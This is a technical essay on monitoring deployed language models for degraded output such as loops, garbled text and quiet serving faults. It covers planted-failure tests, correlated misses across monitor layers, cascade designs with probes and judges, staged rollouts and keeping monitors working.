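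An audit also finds only what the reader recognises, and the calculation counts any wrong answer the reader overlooks as a healthy response. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, and chose a substantial minority of them by methods that don't depend on a model's scores, including random sampling. They saw few important misses. Without knowing how many transcripts were chosen at random, an outsider can't use that result to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate.

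An operator can measure a monitor's detection rate directly by planting known failures. Anthropic inserted five transcripts of deliberately bad behaviour into a day of traffic to test the second stage of its monitoring, which brought four of them to researchers' attention. Because the sample was so small, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. If an operator planted 50 failures and the monitor caught 45, the range would be 78% to 97%.

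For degraded output, the operator could plant recorded loops of different lengths, garbled passages at different positions, and wrong answers to questions with known solutions. Each kind needs its own detection rate, since a single average would depend on how many of each the operator planted. The results apply only to failures that resemble the planted ones. The operator should also send some failures through every system that serves the model. A single failure planted on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have exposed the monitoring gap there, because it would have raised no alarm.

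The remaining approach, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 80 loops in a day's traffic and user reports reveal 50, with 40 loops in both sets. The monitor found 40 of the 50 that users reported, which suggests that it finds 80% of all loops. Its 80 finds would then be 80% of the total:

$$N=\frac{80\times 50}{40}=100$$

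Together the two methods found $80+50-40=90$ different loops, so about 10 escaped both.

This estimate assumes that a loop found by one method is no more likely than any other loop to be found by the second. If both methods find obvious loops and miss subtle ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Suppose the same traffic also contained 100 loops in which the model restated one fact in new words, and neither the monitor nor the users noticed any of them. The calculation would still give 100 loops in total, although there were 200.

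The formula overestimates the number of failures when the methods look for different things. If an n-gram counter finds 80 failures, a script check finds 50, and only two are in both sets, the formula gives 2,000 (80 × 50 ÷ 2). The estimate is that high mostly because it combines loops with garbled text, so the operator should estimate each kind of failure separately.

IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's coding monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others. This overlap gives little information about failures that neither the monitor nor employees would notice, because employees tend to report conspicuous behaviour, which a monitor is also most likely to catch. Taken literally, the formula would still estimate that the monitor had missed nothing.

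### Small faults in large averages

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the average success rate of the whole service, which some operators track to find degraded output. The routing fault at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. As an illustration, if the model normally succeeded on 80% of requests and the fault lowered this to 70% on the requests it affected, the average for the whole service would fall by 0.08 points, to 79.92%.

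To detect that drop, the operator would compare requests from before and after the fault. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With 0.80 and 0.7992, that is roughly 4 million per group, and the operator has to score every one of them as a success or a failure. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the same assumptions give a drop of 1.6 points and about 10,000 requests per group. Fixed prompts can reduce these numbers because the questions are equally hard in both groups.

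The number of scored requests needed falls much further if the operator can separate the affected requests. Comparing success rates of 80% and 70% takes only about 290 requests per group. The operator doesn't have to know in advance which servers are faulty. Suppose the service has 125 equal groups of servers, each handling 0.8% of requests, and one group is faulty. Testing every group at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about six false alarms, so the operator needs a stricter threshold. With that threshold, about 700 scored requests per group are enough, or fewer than 90,000 in total.

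Averages can also hide a concentration of false alarms. At the 5% setting in Gao's agent test, a text monitor raised two false alarms, an overall rate of 2.7%. Both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but a service whose users worked mainly in Slack would have reason to check before relying on the overall rate.

Splitting the data into groups reveals a fault only if it affects some groups more than others. A fault that affects one server in every group lowers all the averages slightly, so comparing them won't reveal it. The caching bug in Claude Code depended on how long a session had been idle, so comparing servers would not have isolated it, but comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones might have.

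## What a layered monitoring design needs

No monitor described so far detects every kind of degraded output, so an operator needs several. A second layer helps to the extent that it catches failures the first one misses.

### How misses and false alarms combine

Suppose one layer misses 20% of failures and another misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of failures get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If they are correlated, the share is

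$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 15%. In the worst case, the weaker layer misses everything that the better one misses. Then 20% of failures get past both, and the weaker layer adds nothing.

Extra layers don't help with a failure that none of them can detect. Suppose a tenth of all failures are fluent wrong answers and every layer is a text statistic that can't detect them. At least 10% of failures then escape, however many layers the operator runs. If the two layers above independently miss 20% and 30% of the other failures, 15.4% of all failures escape (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06). Making both layers perfect would only lower this to 10%. Adding a layer that caught 60% of the fluent wrong answers would help more.

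False alarms add up when any layer can raise an alarm. Three layers with false-alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 3% flag 5.9% of healthy responses if their errors are independent, and never more than 6% however their errors are related. An operator can therefore divide an overall false-alarm limit among the layers without assuming independence. However, the rate at which all the layers miss the same fault can't be calculated from their individual miss rates without knowing how their misses are related.

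Requiring two layers to agree removes most false alarms but also many real ones. With the miss rates above, a false-alarm rate of 5% per layer and independent errors, the results are:

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Better layer alone | 80% | 5% |
| Either layer | 94% | 9.75% |
| Both layers | 56% | 0.25% |

Different layers may raise false alarms on the same healthy text. If a user asks for thirty copies of a sentence, the response would set off both an n-gram count and a compression test. Requiring layers to agree also makes sense only when they are meant to detect the same failure. A script check and a repetition count rarely flag the same response, so an operator who required both would discard nearly every real alarm.

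### Separately written programs fail together

Engineers tested the independence assumption on ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system and agreed not to discuss the work. The researchers ran each program on a million random test cases, and 23 of the programs passed more than 99.9% of them. If the programs had failed independently, two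 or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of those same tests.

Programmers had made similar mistakes without any contact. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was limited to one application, and it was that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless.

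Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separate work can produce joint failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program fails on input $x$. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

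$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the joint failure rate if the monitors fail independently. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to monitors if $\theta(x)$ is the share of similar monitors that miss failure $x$. Suppose such monitors miss 10% of loops on average. If all loops are equally hard to detect, 1% of loops get past both of two monitors. Suppose instead that 80% of loops are verbatim, with a miss rate of 2.5%, and 20% are loose paraphrases, with a miss rate of 40%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but 3.25% of loops get past both monitors.

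Two monitors of different types can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. With methods $A$ and $B$, the joint rate becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if failures that are hard for one method to catch are easy for the other. Suppose half of all failures are loops and half are garbled text. One monitor misses 40% of the loops and no garbled text, and the other misses 40% of the garbled text and no loops. Each misses 20% of all failures. If the misses were independent, 4% of failures would get past both monitors, but here none do.

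### Language models share mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and tested the 48 programs that passed an entry test. At least two programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

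Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. Voting corrected the errors of one unusually bad program, but not a mistake that two of the three shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style.

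Models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In one dataset, two models from different companies with no publicly stated link gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

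These experiments measured wrong answers, not whether monitors miss degraded output. They still matter for model judges, because a judge has to solve a problem to reject a wrong solution. A judge that shares the monitored model's misconception will approve the error, and a second judge from another company may approve it too. Two approvals can therefore be much weaker evidence than the judges' separate error rates suggest. A more accurate judge should miss fewer errors overall, but those it misses may overlap more with the monitored model's own errors.

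### Which differences between layers matter

The most direct support is for layers that use different signals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitors for conversations about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Probes on the model's activations seemed to capture different information from separate classifier models that read the text, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. That result concerns misuse, but the same logic applies to degraded output. A repetition count and a compression test both depend on repeated wording, so both miss a loop that repeats the same content in different words.

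A detector learns whatever distinguishes its training examples. Two probes trained on the same narrow collection of loops will probably both miss the kinds of loops it lacks, even if they read different model layers. Because developers train on much of the same public text, judges built from different models also have this problem, though to a lesser degree.

A layer's place in the system limits which faults it can detect. A probe reads activations before the server picks a token, while a script check can examine the characters the user receives. Layers also need separate switches and logs. At Anthropic, one setting on the contractor platforms turned off both the safety filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

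The evidence that separate teams are enough is weak. The students in 1986 worked at two universities, and Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis that every shared fault involved programs from both. Separate teams help more if each must build on a different signal.

The table compares layers by the failures they detect. "Likely" marks entries that follow from how the layer works but that no experiment or incident described here confirms.

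| Failure | Keyword or script check | Text statistic | Activation monitor | Model judge | Reference test | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | Blind without backreferences | Detects | Warns on some models, if trained on loops | Detects | Untested | Likely |
| Paraphrased loop | Blind | Blind until wording repeats | Warns in reasoning models | Likely | Untested | Likely |
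| Characters from another script | Detects | Sometimes | Untested | Likely | Likely, by replay | Detects |
| Nonsense in ordinary words | Blind | Sometimes | Untested | Likely | Untested | Detects |
| Single wrong answer | Blind | Weak | Untested | Only if it can solve the problem | Not designed for this | Only if the user knows better |
| Quiet degradation from a serving fault | Blind | Blind | Likely blind | Likely blind | Detects if the test reaches the fault | Detects late |

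The entries for verbatim loops come mainly from De Negri and colleagues, whose probes usually gave a warning before a loop began on two models but not on the third. The warning for paraphrased loops comes from *Circular Reasoning*, which found a signal in reasoning models' activations before the text began to repeat. An operator could use four layers to monitor verbatim loops and still have only reference tests and complaints to cover the bottom row.

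### Tests before and during a release

A layered design starts before a model or software change reaches users, when the operator runs the new version on fixed prompts, including prompts that have caused loops, and compares its output with the current version's. The tests need to use the production software, settings and chips at realistic loads, because Anthropic's top-k fault appeared only with certain batch sizes. If the new version loops more or scores lower, the operator doesn't release it.

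A test that always passes may be insensitive. To check, the operator can deliberately damage a copy of the model, for example by storing its weights with too few bits or by making the server skip the most probable token. If the damaged copy also passes, the tests need harder prompts or more of them. Small samples can also miss rare failures. Even if 3,000 test responses contain no loop, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%.

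The next step is a gradual rollout. The operator sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new version and compares its responses with those the old version gives over the same period. Suppose the old version loops in 0.5% of responses and the new one in 1%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 4,700 responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service that produces a million responses a day would collect enough from the new version in about half a day. The old version has to stay available so that the operator can roll back to it if the test raises an alarm.

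A trial release can reveal only the faults that occur in its share of traffic. Anthropic used trial releases in 2025 and still missed its serving faults. The trial group should include every type of chip and every product, and the trial should last long enough for users to resume old sessions. Changes to routing, caching and standing instructions need a trial release too, since they caused much of the trouble in both of Anthropic's incidents. To check the comparison, the operator can occasionally send both groups to the same version. If those comparisons raise alarms much more than 5% of the time, the groups differ in some way unrelated to the release.

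### Checks on every response

Once a version is in full use, the operator can put every response through a length limit, a repetition statistic and a script check. These take very little computing, and a probe adds little more if the operator runs the model itself.

A loop alarm should stop the response, since the rest of it is almost certainly useless. The service can then resample (generate a new response to the same request), but an identical retry may fail in the same way. In the banking system that Wang and colleagues studied, greedy decoding looped in 17 of 22 runs. Even if retries were independent, three attempts would all loop 46% of the time, and retries under greedy decoding are far from independent.

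When a service retries a looped response, it has to change something, usually the temperature. Since a higher temperature can replace a loop with an invented answer, the service should send retried responses to a judge more often than ordinary ones. It should also record the first attempt as a failure. If it logs just the successful retry, a rising loop rate will show up only as slower responses and higher costs.

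For stray characters, the service can resample once and record which server produced them. A weaker signal, such as a short run of low-confidence tokens, justifies a log entry but not an interruption. *Operational detectors (15)* uses a similar scheme. By default, the library logs low- and medium-severity findings and sends an alert for high-severity ones. According to its documentation, operational problems rarely justify withholding a response. The exception is a response far too long for its prompt, which operators can choose to block.

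The operator checks this layer with planted failures, as described in the section on coverage. Some of the planted loops should vary slightly between copies, because almost any repetition rule would do well on a test that used only exact copies.

### A judge for a small share of traffic

In a cascade, a judge reads only the responses that the first checks flagged. Those checks can have a fairly high false-alarm rate because a flag only sends the response to the judge.

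Published cost figures come from systems that screen for misuse. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues later tried a cascade in which a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a model roughly three times as expensive. If a first-stage check costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it checks every exchange, even though each check is cheaper.

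Anthropic therefore replaced the small model in the final system with a probe that screens every exchange. A combination of a probe and a separate classifier then examines the exchanges it flags. This system used about an eighth of the computation of the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth of that needed to run one large classifier on everything. In a shadow deployment, where a monitor runs on real traffic without acting on it, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. An operator can also use a shadow deployment to set a new monitor's threshold before its alarms affect users.

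Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for Google's Gemini models. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to the language model, its error rate was lower than that of either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. One version of the cascade outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. For degraded output, two thresholds would let a service stop an obvious loop immediately and use the language model only for long lists and repetitive code.

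Neither result shows how well a cascade catches loops or garbled text. The judge also never receives the failures that the first stage misses.

For this reason, the judge should also receive a random sample of unflagged responses. Suppose the first checks flag 10,000 of a million daily responses and the operator adds 5,000 unflagged ones at random, so the judge examines 1.5% of traffic. If it finds no failures in the random sample, up to 0.06% of unflagged responses could still be failures, or about 600 a day. That limit assumes the judge detects every failure, so people need to read some of the responses it approved.

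When the judge confirms a failure, the service can replace the response if the user is still waiting. Otherwise, it adds the failure to the count for that server and model version. Several confirmed failures from one server justify alerting an engineer.

### Reference tests and user reports

Reference tests run continuously on the live service because per-response checks can't detect quiet degradation. An inexpensive test, such as log-probability tracking, can run every hour. A scored set of tasks, which shows whether quality has dropped, can run less often and whenever the hourly test detects a change. If the fault is limited to some servers, the operator takes them out of service. If it began with a recent change, the operator reverses that change before looking for the cause.

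The operator can check that these tests work by routing some of them to a deliberately altered server. After a planned update, the operator needs to replace the reference answers, or every later test will raise an alarm. The operator should first confirm that the new version is good, because reference answers taken from a faulty system make the fault look normal.

User reports come last because they arrive late, but they cover situations nobody thought to test. The feedback button should automatically attach the model version, server, time and session length. A jump in complaints within one group can then trigger the scored tasks on the same servers. Staff can test this channel by submitting a few reports about a planted fault and measuring how long the reports take to reach an engineer.

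Developers report using parts of this design, mostly to detect and prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes evaluations before release, classifiers that run during conversations, and later analysis across many conversations. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the service can steer the answer by adding instructions to the model's prompt and, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. The later analysis groups conversations by topic or condenses them into summaries, so staff can find patterns that no single conversation shows. A slow rise in forgetful answers is one such pattern, though the page does not describe using the tools to find it.

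### Keeping the monitors working

Monitors can lose accuracy when the model changes. A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. De Negri and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their three models, and the best layer to read was layer 15 in two models and layer 5 in the third. After any change to the model's weights, the operator has to retest the probe and may have to retrain it.

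Text statistics don't need retraining, but their thresholds may need to change if the new model writes longer answers or more lists. Recalibrating them requires at least 299 fresh, independent, healthy responses for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. A judge run by another company can also change. The operator can keep a fixed set of labelled responses, run the judge on them regularly, and investigate if its verdicts shift.

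A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, so silence is informative only if alarms are normally frequent. If a repetition check normally raises 20 alarms an hour, an hour with none almost certainly means that the check or its logging has failed. If a script check averages one alarm a day, there is a 37% chance that it will raise none on a given day even when it is working, and the operator would have to wait three days for the chance of continued silence to fall to 5%. Checks that rarely raise alarms therefore need to be tested with planted failures on a schedule. If the operator plants a garbled response every hour, a missing alarm will alert staff to a problem within the hour.

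The alert for missing alarms has to run outside the system it checks. Otherwise, one wrong setting can turn off the monitor, its log and the warning that both are off.

### Delay, privacy and too many alarms

Only a check that may change the response has to finish before the user reads it. Other checks can run afterwards, so adding them need not slow the service down. Even with a fast check, hiding a loop completely means delaying the text. In tests by De Negri and colleagues, rep/ℓ, the share of recent tokens that repeat, typically raised an alarm 230 to 301 tokens after the loop began. At 50 tokens a second, a service would have to hold back about five or six seconds of text from every user to hide a failure that affects few of them. Most services would do better to show the text immediately and replace it if an alarm follows.

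Privacy limits what people can read, but most of the layers don't require anyone to read conversations. The service can compute a repetition score or a script count and keep only the number. Reference tests use the operator's own prompts. Human audits are harder to reconcile with privacy, but they are needed to find out what the automatic layers miss. An operator can audit conversations that users submit as feedback, but those over-represent failures that users notice. A small random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to have them reviewed would give a better estimate.

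The number of alarms is a more serious problem. If three layers each flag 1% of a million healthy responses a day, they produce up to 30,000 false alarms daily. Staff can't read that many, and if most of the ones they do read are false, they will start to dismiss real ones. Individual alarms should therefore trigger automatic actions, and staff should be alerted to changes in the alarm rate.

Even a monitor with many false alarms can give a clear signal this way. Suppose it normally flags 5% of responses, nearly all of them healthy. Over 100,000 independent responses, chance would move that figure by about 0.07 percentage points. A rise to 6% would be unmistakable, although most of the flags would still be wrong. The rise might come from a new kind of request rather than a fault, so the judge should examine a sample before the operator rolls anything back.

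### Whether two simple rules are enough for loops

For verbatim loops, the evidence mostly supports the view that a length limit and a repetition rule are enough. With thresholds set for false alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses, rep/ℓ caught practically every loop on all three models that De Negri and colleagues tested. The length limit caught the rest, because every loop in the study ran to the limit. A probe would have given earlier warnings on two models, but no study has shown that acting on those warnings gives users better answers.

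The choice of rule still matters. A rule that counted how often the latest word sequence had occurred caught 99% of loops on Apertus but only 81% on Llama. The case for two rules is also weaker for reasoning models, because their healthy answers can be very long and their loops can begin as paraphrases, so their operators have more reason to add a judge or a probe.

The sceptic's argument covers only loops. Neither rule detects a Thai character in an English answer or a decline in the quality of a server's answers. An operator with a small budget could start with the two rules, then add a script check and an hourly reference test before buying a more sophisticated loop detector.
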